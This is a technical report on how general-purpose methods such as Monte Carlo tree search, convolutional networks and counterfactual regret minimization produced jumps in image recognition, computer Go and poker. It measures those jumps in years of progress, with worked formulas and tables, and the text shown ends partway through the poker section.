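# Sudden catch-up when general-purpose methods reach lagging domains

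## General-purpose methods, hand-built systems and the size of a jump

For decades, the best artificial intelligence (AI) program for a task was usually one that specialists had built by hand for that task alone. In Go, poker, image recognition and several other fields, these programs improved slowly until researchers introduced a more general method, and then performance rose sharply. AI forecasters study these episodes partly to judge whether a fast takeoff, an abrupt jump from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, is likely.

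Two Go programs from 1993 show the contrast. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993) described a program that one person wrote part time over ten years. It had about 30,000 lines of code, some 200 rules for suggesting moves, more than 700 patterns of stones with over 4,000 moves attached, and a library of over 36,000 standard corner moves, many from published Go books. It looked at fewer than a hundred positions before choosing a move. It had won the United States computer championship three times and ranked 13 kyu, a modest amateur grade (kyu grades run from about 30, for beginners, to 1, the strongest).

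The Go program Gobble, described in *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993), had almost no built-in knowledge of the game. It repeatedly played the current position out to the end with largely random moves, counted the score each time, and then chose the move with the best average result. *Developments on Monte Carlo Go* (Bouzy and Helmstetter) points out that Gobble's only knowledge beyond the rules was that a player should not fill in the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. In an example of this kind of evaluation from *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), random play wins 73 percent of the time after move A and 54 percent after move B, so the program chooses A.

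Gobble played Go badly, at about 25 kyu on a 9×9 board. About ten years later, Bouzy and Helmstetter tried Gobble's method again on faster computers. On the 9×9 board, their two programs were about as strong as Indigo, a program with extensive built-in Go knowledge, but lost to GNU Go, another program of that kind, by more than thirty points a game.

A *domain* here is a task or family of tasks with its own researchers and measure of performance, such as Go or protein structure prediction. The Many Faces of Go is a *hand-built system*, meaning that its performance depends mainly on rules, features or models that specialists wrote for the domain. Random playouts are a *general-purpose method*, one for learning, search or equilibrium-finding that works in many domains with little domain knowledge. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a competition in which programs receive only the rules of a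 game and must play it. Virtually all the entrants in the years before 2014 used some version of playouts with a search tree.

The *arrival* of a general-purpose method is its first competitive use in a domain that hand-built systems lead. Gobble's use does not count as an arrival because it was not competitive. A *lagging domain* is one whose best systems perform well below what methods and hardware available elsewhere would allow. A *catch-up* is a jump that closes this gap.

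It is hard to tell in advance whether a domain is lagging or merely difficult. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001) surveyed computer Go and found that every programmer had a different evaluation function, the part of a program that scores a position. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, judged the best evaluation functions of this kind to be at beginner level. Go has about 200 possible moves a turn, and an early stone can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. An observer in 2001 could reasonably have concluded that Go was just hard, and the claim that it lagged became easy to defend only after somebody had closed the gap.

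Several of the general-purpose methods in this history are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. Training sets the weights, usually from a random start. The network produces an answer for a labelled example, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change that error. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with more examples, often millions. The network learns features such as the shape of a cat's ear from these examples, so programmers don't have to describe them. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image,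 so it can detect a shape in one corner after learning it in another. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes a sequence such as a sentence by computing, for each word, how much information to take from each of the other words available to it.

### Measuring a jump in years

Calling progress sudden requires a rate to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected cases from many technologies, including ships, bridges, explosives and chess programs, and measured each advance by how many years early it came.

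The first step is to choose a metric and find its history. The second is to decide which stretch of that history forms the prior trend, and whether it looks linear, exponential or something else. AI Impacts (2019) takes the yearly rate as the average progress between the first and last points of the stretch, without fitting a line through the points between. The size of the jump is then:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly rate − years since the last value

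This is the same as taking the improvement beyond the trend and dividing it by the yearly rate. In the group's example, a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

In this report, a *discontinuity* is a jump of at least ten years, the threshold AI Impacts uses for reporting jumps. A point far from the trend line is not very surprising when the older data were sparse or erratic, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust".

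The formula compares a domain only with its own past. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress in one step, the jump is zero. A large jump does not establish a catch-up without separate evidence, because the formula does not account for what methods were available elsewhere.

### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

The ImageNet image-classification contest ran every year from 2010. Each team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored them all on the same held-out test images. Each image has one correct label, but a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, so a program gets five guesses. Its top-5 error is the share of images for which all five are wrong (Russakovsky, Deng, Su and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

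The winners of 2010 and 2011 were hand-built systems, except for a last stage that learned from data. They computed features that specialists had designed, such as SIFT, which summarises a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. They then trained a fairly simple classifier on those features.

AlexNet was a convolutional network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition under the team name SuperVision. According to the published results, it worked from raw pixel values, had 60 million weights, and took about a week to train on two graphics processors (GPUs). Its error was 16.4 percent. The best hand-built entry that year had an error of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

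AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at 3, 4 or 6 years, depending on how one expresses the error. The calculation requires only the winning error rates from the three contests, which were 28.2, 25.8 and 16.4 percent.

| Metric | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain 2010–11 | Gain 2011–12 | Years of progress | Minus the one year elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
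| Error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal (images per error) | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate more plausible measures of progress than the raw rate, because cutting errors from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than cutting them from 2 to 1 percent. By all three measures, one of the best-known sudden advances in AI is a jump but is not large enough to count as a discontinuity.

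I would not lean on that verdict.

The contest had run only twice before, so the prior trend is just the difference between two results, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". Russakovsky and colleagues list only eleven teams for 2010 and four for 2011. The 2011 winner, a team from Xerox, had cut its own error from 33.6 to 25.8 percent in a year, still with hand-designed features. If the record had improved at that pace, AlexNet would have been barely ahead of the trend. But AlexNet would count as a discontinuity if the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point higher, because the jump, measured on the reciprocal of the error rate, would then have been almost twelve years.

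The winning error kept falling quickly after 2012. It was 11.7 percent in 2013 and 6.7 percent in 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57 percent for 2015. Relative to the previous year, the error fell by 9 percent in 2011, 36 percent in 2012, 29 percent in 2013, 43 percent in 2014 and 47 percent in 2015. The drops in 2014 and 2015 were therefore larger than the one in 2012, AlexNet's year. That year looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single leap, and converting its drop alone into years of earlier progress leaves out the trend.

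Human performance provides another scale for measuring a jump. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained volunteers tried the task, and their median score was 81 percent correct. A person who had practised on the categories got 94.9 percent correct. AlexNet was the first entrant to beat the untrained median, and programs passed the trained annotator three years later.

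### Elo ratings and other choices of metric

Games have no error rate, so researchers often use Elo ratings, which turn results between players into a scale of strength. If player A has rating R(A) and player B has rating R(B), A's expected score in a game, with a win worth 1 and a draw a half, is:

E(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))

If A is rated 200 points above B, A's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^−0.5), or about 0.76. That is a 76 percent chance of winning if draws are impossible, as in Go when White gets 7.5 points for moving second, since the half point prevents ties. Only the difference in ratings matters. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 800 points gives a 99 percent chance of winning and a lead of 1,200 gives 99.9 percent. Going from an 800-point lead to a 1,200-point lead is a gain of 400 Elo points, but it would barely show on a plot of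 win rates against a fixed opponent.

Board size makes a similar difference in Go. Bouzy and Helmstetter's programs were competitive with Indigo on the 9×9 board. On the 13×13 board, one of them trailed Indigo by 17 points over twenty games, and on the full 19×19 board, the other lost seven games to GNU Go by an average of 83 points. Random playouts would therefore appear earlier in a history of small-board Go than in a history of the full game.

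The measured size of a jump also depends on the length of the baseline. Hand-built entries made no progress in 2012. Including that year in the prior trend halves the yearly rate and raises AlexNet's jump on the reciprocal from about 6 years to more than 12.

A new program may also run on much more powerful hardware than the program it beats, and a plain rating does not separate the effect of the hardware from that of the program. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts proposed measuring the jump in Go by Elo "adjusted for hardware". One could adjust for team size in the same way, by measuring progress per person working on the problem. Progress in a domain where one programmer works part time can speed up simply because a laboratory assigns twenty people to it.

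### Four causes of a jump

A jump can come from a method imported from outside the domain, an invention inside it, more computation, more effort, or a combination of these. Only the imported method produces a catch-up in the full sense, and evidence for that must include the method's earlier success elsewhere.

Computation is the easiest to isolate, because one can run the same program with more of it. Bouzy and Helmstetter did this on the small board and found that the first tenfold increase helped much more than the second. With 1,000 random games per decision, their program lost by an average of 12.7 points to a copy that used 10,000. A version that used 100,000 beat the 10,000-game copy by only 3.2 points.

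The number of people and teams working on a problem indicates how much effort went into it. Effort does not explain AlexNet's result, since AlexNet had three authors and the runner-up had seven. It may explain part of the later improvement. In 2013, 24 teams entered the ImageNet contest, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and 36 entered in 2014. Most of the new teams used convolutional networks, so the error rates alone cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the extra effort.

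AlexNet's jump had at least three ingredients: convolutional networks, dropout and GPUs. LeNet, a convolutional network from 1998, was already used to recognise images, so the method came from outside the domain only if the domain is defined as the ImageNet contest rather than image recognition as a whole. Dropout, a technique that helped the network avoid memorising its training images, was a recent invention. GPUs supplied the computation, though a team from Amsterdam had already used one in 2011 to train the classifier in a hand-built system. Separating the contributions would require training the same network without dropout, or on an earlier year's hardware, and the contest results include no such runs.

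Go is mixed in a different way. Brügmann worked at a physics institute and took the idea of random sampling from statistical physics, so the idea was clearly imported. But random sampling became strong only in 2006, when computer Go researchers combined it with a search tree. Gelly and colleagues say the resulting method began in Go and then spread to other parts of AI. A general-purpose method can therefore start in the domain where it first causes a jump.

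## Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks in computer Go

Computer Go programs improved suddenly twice, each time after several years of slow progress. In 2006 and 2007, programmers added a search tree to random playouts like those Gobble had used. In 2015, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, added neural networks to that search.

### Why hand-built programs stalled

The strong chess programs of the 1990s used alpha–beta search, which examines possible sequences of moves to some depth, scores the final positions with an evaluation function, and works back from those scores to the best first move. It skips any branch that cannot change the result. The computation required depends on the branching factor, the number of legal moves per turn, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put at about 35 for chess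 and 250 for Go. At those rates, there are about 1.5 million possible four-move sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

In the best case, alpha–beta search skips enough positions that each extra move of depth multiplies the work by only the square root of the branching factor. That square root is about 6 in chess and 16 in Go. If processors double in speed every two years, a chess program can search one move deeper about every five years, and a Go program about every eight.

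A shallow search can play well if the evaluation function is good. In chess, counting the pieces on each side gives a usable score. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, call such counts "next to worthless" in Go. The score in Go depends on which groups of stones will survive, and working that out requires a separate search. The program Many Faces of Go ran a small alpha–beta search on each group and used the results in its overall score, which made every evaluation slow. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, identify the lack of a fast, reasonable evaluation function as the main obstacle to progress.

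Searching deeper helps little when a program incorrectly scores the positions at the end of its search. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, while chess programs used them to search deeper.

Results from the Ing Cup, a yearly tournament for Go programs, show the pace of progress before that. The winner played three young humans, often trainee professionals, who gave it a handicap of extra stones at the start. One stone is worth roughly one amateur grade. Couëtoux and colleagues report that a program first won with 17 stones in 1991 and with 11 in 1997. By the last contest, in 2000, none had won with nine. Even these results may overstate the programs' strength. *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010) recounts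 that in 1998 Martin Müller, a computer Go researcher, gave the program The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and still won.

### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

Random playouts are flawed because the opponent in them also plays at random. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds the one correct reply out of fifty. In a random playout, the opponent makes that reply immediately only 2 percent of the time, so the move looks excellent. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in his program Crazy Stone in 2006, corrects this by recording which replies worked.

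The record is a tree of positions. For each move from each position, the program stores how many simulated games have tried it and how many of those ended in a win. It then repeats four steps, thousands of times per turn:

1. **Selection.** The program starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree, picking the most promising one each time, until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain.
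2. **Expansion.** It adds that position to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It plays the game out from there to the end, with random or lightly guided moves for both sides.
4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the counts for every move on the path it took through the tree.

When time runs out, the program plays the best-scoring or, in many versions, the most-tried move.

Selection needs a rule for "most promising". Always taking the highest win rate would be a mistake, because one unlucky playout could bury a good move for good. The Go program MoGo used a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which picks the move m with the highest value of:

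score(m) = w(m) ÷ n(m) + c × √(ln N ÷ n(m))

Here n(m) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, w(m) is the number of those that were wins, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is the win rate. The second is a bonus for moves with few trials, and it shrinks as the trials add up. With c = 0.6 and 100 simulations so far, three moves might look like this:

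| Move | Trials | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst record. If that simulation is a loss, C's score drops to 0.75 and the program goes back to A. If it is a win, the score rises to 0.84 and C gets another try.

When the opponent is to move, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side. It therefore spends more and more of its simulations on strong replies, and a move with one good refutation loses its high average once the search finds that refutation. Gelly and Silver cite a proof that, with unlimited time and memory, the values converge on the result of perfect play. Hand-built evaluation functions offered no such guarantee. A programmer with a faster machine could also get a better evaluation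 by running more simulations.

### What RAVE adds

UCT has to try every move in a position several times before its counts are informative, and Go offers hundreds of moves. Rapid action value estimation (RAVE) makes an early estimate from simulations the program has already run. For each move, it counts how often a player won the simulations in which they made that move at any later point. Gobble had used the same shortcut in 1993. In an example from Gelly and Silver, a program has lost both simulations that began with a certain move but won three of the five in which it made that move later. RAVE favours this move, although the plain win rate favours a different one.

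The guess fails when other stones change what the move does, as they often do in close fighting. The program therefore relies on it less as direct trials accumulate:

value(m) = (1 − β) × (win rate of m played now) + β × (win rate of m played at any later point)

β = √(k ÷ (3N + k))

With k = 1,000, the weight β on the guess is 1 before any simulation, 0.5 after 1,000 and 0.18 after 10,000.

Gelly and Silver tested MoGo against the hand-built GNU Go on the 9×9 board, with 3,000 simulations per move. MoGo won 24 percent of its games without RAVE and between 50 and 60 percent with it. Giving the moves in each new position starting values learned from self-play raised the win rate to 69 percent.

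In these tests MoGo did best with c set to zero, which removes UCT's bonus. RAVE was already supplying information about moves the program had hardly tried. Couëtoux and colleagues also consider the bonus rule not essential on large problems. They consider the choice of moves in the playouts and the starting values in the tree more important, and both draw on knowledge of Go.

MoGo's playouts used a little knowledge of this kind. After each move, the program first tried to rescue any of its own stones that the opponent could capture next. If it couldn't, it looked for a move next to the last one that matched one of a few small patterns, then for a capture. Otherwise it played at random. This set of rules was tiny compared with the pattern libraries of older programs, and choosing the rules took a lot of trial and error. Rimmel and colleagues point out that making the playouts stronger could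 make the whole program weaker, because balancing the two sides' mistakes mattered more.

### The size of the first jump

Go programs play each other on the Computer Go Server, which fixes GNU Go's rating at 1800 Elo. Gelly and Silver give these approximate ratings for the 9×9 board:

| Year | Program | Method | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Indigo | Patterns and random playouts | 1400 |
| 2006 | GNU Go, The Many Faces of Go | Patterns and alpha–beta search | 1800 |
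| 2006 | Crazy Stone, first version | Monte Carlo tree search | just over 1800 |
| 2007 | RLGO | Weights for small shapes, relearned at every move | 2100 |
| 2007 | MoGo, Crazy Stone | Tree search with RAVE and Go knowledge | 2500 |
| 2009 | Fuego | The same | 2700 |
| 2010 | Zen, The Many Faces of Go (rebuilt) | The same | 2700 |

The first tree-search program only matched the hand-built ones. A gain of 700 points, enough for an expected score of 98 percent, came about a year later.

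More than half of MoGo's lead over GNU Go came from extra simulations. With 3,000 simulations per move, MoGo's rating was 1960. With its full ten minutes per game, which allowed between 20,000 and 300,000 simulations per move, its rating was 2320, and a better formula for β and some tuning raised it to 2480. GNU Go had no comparable way to turn computing time into strength.

The table starts in 2006, so it has no prior trend from which to calculate a jump in years, but there is a rough trend for the full 19×19 board. The Many Faces of Go ranked 13 kyu in 1993, and the best hand-built programs eventually reached 5 kyu on KGS, a server where programs play against people. If they reached that rank around 2006, hand-built programs gained eight grades in 13 years. MoGo then reached 2 kyu in 2007, and Zen held 4 dan by early 2011. (Dan grades count upwards from 1 dan, one step above 1 kyu.) This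 second gain of eight grades took about five years. It would have taken 13 at the old rate, so the jump is eight years, a little short of a discontinuity.

That figure depends heavily on the 1993 grade, which comes from a different rating system. If The Many Faces of Go would have ranked 11 kyu on the later scale, the prior trend was slower, and the jump equals twelve years of progress at that slower rate.

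Games against professionals, most of which Rimmel and colleagues list, show the same improvement. In 2008 MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap, and Crazy Stone beat a 4-dan professional with eight stones and then with seven. In 2009 MoGo won with seven stones against Chou Chun-hsun, a 9-dan professional and winner of a major international title. A few months later four leading programs played Chou with the same handicap and none won. By 2012 Zen could beat a top professional with four stones but not with three, according to *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016).

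These matches overstate how much the programs themselves improved, because some ran on exceptional hardware. MoGo used 800 processors of the Dutch national supercomputer for one of its seven-stone wins.

### A jump or a steady stone a year?

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at many of the same ratings and found that Go programs improved much more smoothly, by about one stone a year for three decades. She attributed around half of the improvement to hardware.

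The two accounts of the overall rate are fairly consistent. Programs rose from 13 kyu in 1993 to 4 dan in 2011, which is 16 grades in 18 years, or 0.9 a year, the same as Grace's figure. That average hides an acceleration from about 0.6 grades a year over the first 13 years to 1.6 over the last five. Grace's data for the early years could hardly have revealed the change, because programs seldom played rated games then and she had to rely on informed guesses by Fotland and a Go website. Her best early series, the Ing Cup handicaps, is uneven, with the record improving by four stones in one year and not at all in three others.

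Her estimate for hardware is harder to apply to the years before 2006 because it rests on tests of three Monte Carlo programs, Pachi, MoGo and FatMan. In those tests, each doubling of computation added about 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns. For the programs of 2000 to 2006, the record on computer-go.info suggests that hardware contributed almost nothing.

Even after 2006, hardware's share of the improvement depends on how many Elo points make a grade. If processors double in speed every two years, hardware adds about 50 points a year. Gelly and Silver report a gain of about 700 points and eight grades on the full board, which implies about 90 points per grade. At that rate, hardware adds a little over half a grade a year. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan grade with 230 points, which would cut hardware's contribution to about a fifth of a grade a year.

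So Grace's average is sound, but it does not rule out a jump in 2006 and 2007. The new method raised the rate of progress, partly by using processor speed that the older programs had wasted.

### How much came from outside Go

The bonus in UCT is the only one of these techniques that clearly came from outside Go, and MoGo later did without it. It comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies how a gambler should divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Programs for backgammon, poker and Scrabble also used Monte Carlo evaluation, but Go programmers already had random playouts from Gobble. Coulom devised the search tree for a Go program, and RAVE extended a shortcut used in Gobble.

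By this report's definitions, Go was only partly a lagging domain in 2006, because no other field had a finished method that Go programmers were ignoring.

The hardware, however, had been sufficient for some time. MoGo beat GNU Go in 69 percent of games with 3,000 simulations per move, less than a sixth of what a 2007 machine could run even in the slowest part of a ten-minute game. If anyone had known what program to run, a machine from about 2001 would have been fast enough to beat GNU Go on the small board, given that processor speed doubled every two years.

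### AlphaGo

After 2012 the programs got stuck. Lee and colleagues describe a barrier at four handicap stones that lasted until late 2015.

The method that broke it came from image recognition, where convolutional networks had become dominant after 2012. In December 2014 two teams, one of them from DeepMind, trained such networks to predict the moves of expert Go players. DeepMind's network predicted the correct move 55 percent of the time, compared with 41 to 44 percent for the other team's. As with playouts, someone had tried convolutional networks in Go long before. Gelly and Silver mention an earlier one that learned from 3,000 games of self-play and beat The Many Faces of Go, set to a low level, on the 9×9 board.

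DeepMind's program AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and put two kinds of network inside it. Silver and colleagues trained them in three stages:

- A *policy network* takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, and predicted the human move 57 percent of the time.
- A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights towards winning. With no search at all, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a tree-search program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.
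- A *value network* takes a position and estimates who will win. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. When the team used many positions from the same human games, the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge.

In the selection step, AlphaGo adds a bonus to each move's average value so far and picks the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to P(m) ÷ (1 + n(m)), where P(m) is the policy network's probability for the move and n(m) is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with the moves that a strong human would consider and rarely tries the other two hundred. At the new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. The team used the network that imitated humans for P(m) because it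 worked better there than the stronger self-trained one. They suggest this is because humans consider a wider spread of good moves.

DeepMind ran a tournament among Go programs with a limit of five seconds a move, and AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games. Its rating was 2890, compared with 1929 for Crazy Stone and 1888 for Zen. A version running on many machines reached 3140 and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016, AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

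AlphaGo's advance looks less dramatic against the trend in handicaps. Programs needed four stones against top professionals in 2012 and none in 2016, an average gain of one stone a year, which is exactly Grace's long-run rate. Measured only from 2015, after programs had been stuck at four stones for three years, AlphaGo was three or four years ahead of the trend, which is still not close to a discontinuity.

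### How much of AlphaGo's lead was hardware and effort

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argued after the Fan Hui match that one should adjust AlphaGo's lead for computation, data and team size before crediting it to better algorithms. The distributed version in DeepMind's tournament used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, while Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, whereas Grace found that most earlier Go programs were the work of one or two people or a university group. Brundage also noted that Zen and a program from Facebook had been improving quickly with their own neural networks in the months before the match.

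DeepMind's own tests allow a rough check of the hardware part. They gave AlphaGo two seconds a move and varied the machine:

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

With one GPU, AlphaGo was only about 250 points above Crazy Stone's tournament rating. A second GPU added 557 points, and the next six added only 152, probably because 40 parallel searches had been queuing for a single GPU. The one-GPU result therefore reflects a badly balanced machine more than a weak method, and it overstates how much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was some 800 points ahead, about two thirds of the distributed version's lead.

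Moving Crazy Stone from 32 CPUs to the larger cluster's 1,202 would have been a little over five doublings. At 100 points per doubling, which is generous given the diminishing returns, it would have gained about 520 points and still trailed by nearly 700.

The clearest evidence that the networks mattered comes from removing them. Silver and colleagues did this on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs:

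| Parts in use | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network, playouts | 2890 |
| Policy network, playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network, value network | 2177 |
| Value network, playouts | 2077 |
| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 |
| Playouts only | 1457 |

Without either network, AlphaGo was a mediocre tree-search program, well below Crazy Stone. Both networks together added more than 1,400 points.

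Brundage's point holds better for training than for play. The networks took about four weeks to train on 50 GPUs. Lee and colleagues calculate that a team with four GPUs would have needed a year to train them, plus more than six years to generate the self-play positions. The second figure is probably far too high, because it assumes 100 playouts for each position, whereas Silver and colleagues describe one game per position. At one game per position, it falls to about 24 days. A year per attempt would still have been impractical for most people who wrote Go programs, especially as they would have needed more than one attempt to get the settings right. A large laboratory probably brought the result forward by some years, even though the method accounts for most of the difference in strength.

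### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo still contained a fair amount of Go knowledge. Its playouts used small patterns and a few hand-written features. Its networks received 48 grids of information about the board, including the number of empty points next to each chain of stones and whether a ladder, a common chasing sequence, would end in capture. These inputs helped somewhat. A version given only the stones and the order of recent moves won 34 percent of its games against the full version, a loss of about 115 Elo points.

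*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. It began by playing completely at random against itself (DeepMind, 2017). After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May 2017 (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). That score corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points.

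The program with the least Go knowledge thus became the strongest, but it appeared 19 months after the match with Lee Sedol. Both earlier jumps had come from programs that combined a general-purpose method with knowledge people had put in by hand.

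## Counterfactual regret minimization in computer poker

Go players can see the whole board, but poker players hide some of their cards, which makes a move's value harder to work out. A player who bets only with strong cards gives them away, and one who always bluffs soon loses money. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the poker program Libratus, point out that the value of an action therefore depends on how often the player takes it. A poker program also cannot judge a position in isolation, the way Monte Carlo tree search does in Go, because the best play in that position depends on what both players would have done with other cards.

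Most research has used two-player Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four betting rounds. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. The rules fix the size of each bet in *limit* hold'em, while in *no-limit* hold'em a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips.

According to *SpinGPT* (2025), early programs relied mainly on hand-written rules and formulas, and played competently only in restricted versions of poker. In 2003, researchers at the University of Alberta introduced PsOpti, which instead used game theory to calculate its strategy.

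### Equilibrium and abstraction

An *information set* is a group of game states that a player cannot tell apart. If you hold two kings and your opponent has just raised, each hand the opponent might have gives a different state. Those states all belong to one information set, so you must play the same way in each. A strategy gives the probability of each action in every information set.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A strategy's *exploitability* is its average loss to the opponent who plays best against it, so an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Poker researchers express exploitability in thousandths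 of a big blind (mbb) per hand, where the big blind is the larger of two compulsory opening bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, and a professional considers a win rate of 50 mbb per hand sizeable.

The first way to compute an equilibrium was to list every complete plan a player could follow and solve the resulting table by linear programming, a technique for optimising a quantity under linear constraints. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) illustrates why this fails with Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards that has only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 plans. In the 1990s game theorists found a more compact formulation, whose size grows only in proportion to the size of the game. Limit hold'em was still far too large, with about 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. Daphne Koller, one of those theorists, wrote with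 Avi Pfeffer in 1997 that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to" solve full-scale poker.

PsOpti's designers therefore used *abstraction*, which means solving a smaller game that resembles the real one and playing its solution. They grouped similar hands into buckets and restricted the betting. The program played every hand in a bucket the same way.

### How the algorithm works

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) finds an approximate equilibrium by having a program play against itself and correct its strategy after every round. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*.

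The correction uses an older rule, *regret matching*. The regret for an action is the payoff it would have earned minus the payoff the player actually got. The program adds up these regrets over all rounds so far and then chooses action a with probability:

p(a) = R⁺(a) ÷ (sum of R⁺ over all actions)

R⁺(a) is the total regret for a, or zero if that total is negative. If no action has positive regret, the program picks an action at random, with equal probability for each.

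For example, in rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Both players start by choosing each move with equal probability. In round 1, A plays rock and B plays paper, so A loses. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so A's regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In round 2, A therefore plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. B won round 1 and has no positive regret, so B keeps equal probabilities. Suppose A now plays scissors and B plays paper again.

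| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's total regret after round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A's total regret after round 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| B's total regret after round 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| B's total regret after round 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In round 3, A will play scissors every time and B will play rock every time. The current strategies can keep changing in response to each other, but their averages over many rounds approach the equilibrium of 1/3 for each move. After two rounds, A's average is not yet close, at 1/6 rock, 1/3 paper and 1/2 scissors.

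Poker has a long sequence of decisions, and applying regret matching to complete plans would mean storing a regret for every one of those plans. CFR instead applies it separately in each information set:

1. Start with equal probabilities for every action.
2. For each action in an information set, calculate the average payoff of always taking it there, and subtract the average payoff of the current strategy.
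3. Multiply the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead there if the player were trying to reach that point. The result is the *counterfactual regret*.
4. Add it to the running total for that action, and use regret matching to set the probabilities for the next round.
5. After many rounds, output the average strategy.

Suppose always calling would win 3 chips on average, the current strategy wins 1, and the probability in step 3 is 0.2. The regret for calling then rises by 0.4. This probability leaves out the player's own choices, so the program keeps learning about situations that its current strategy rarely reaches (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

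Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets in the separate information sets, so reducing each of these is enough to limit overall regret. If both players' average regret falls below a small number ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy. The guaranteed limit on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

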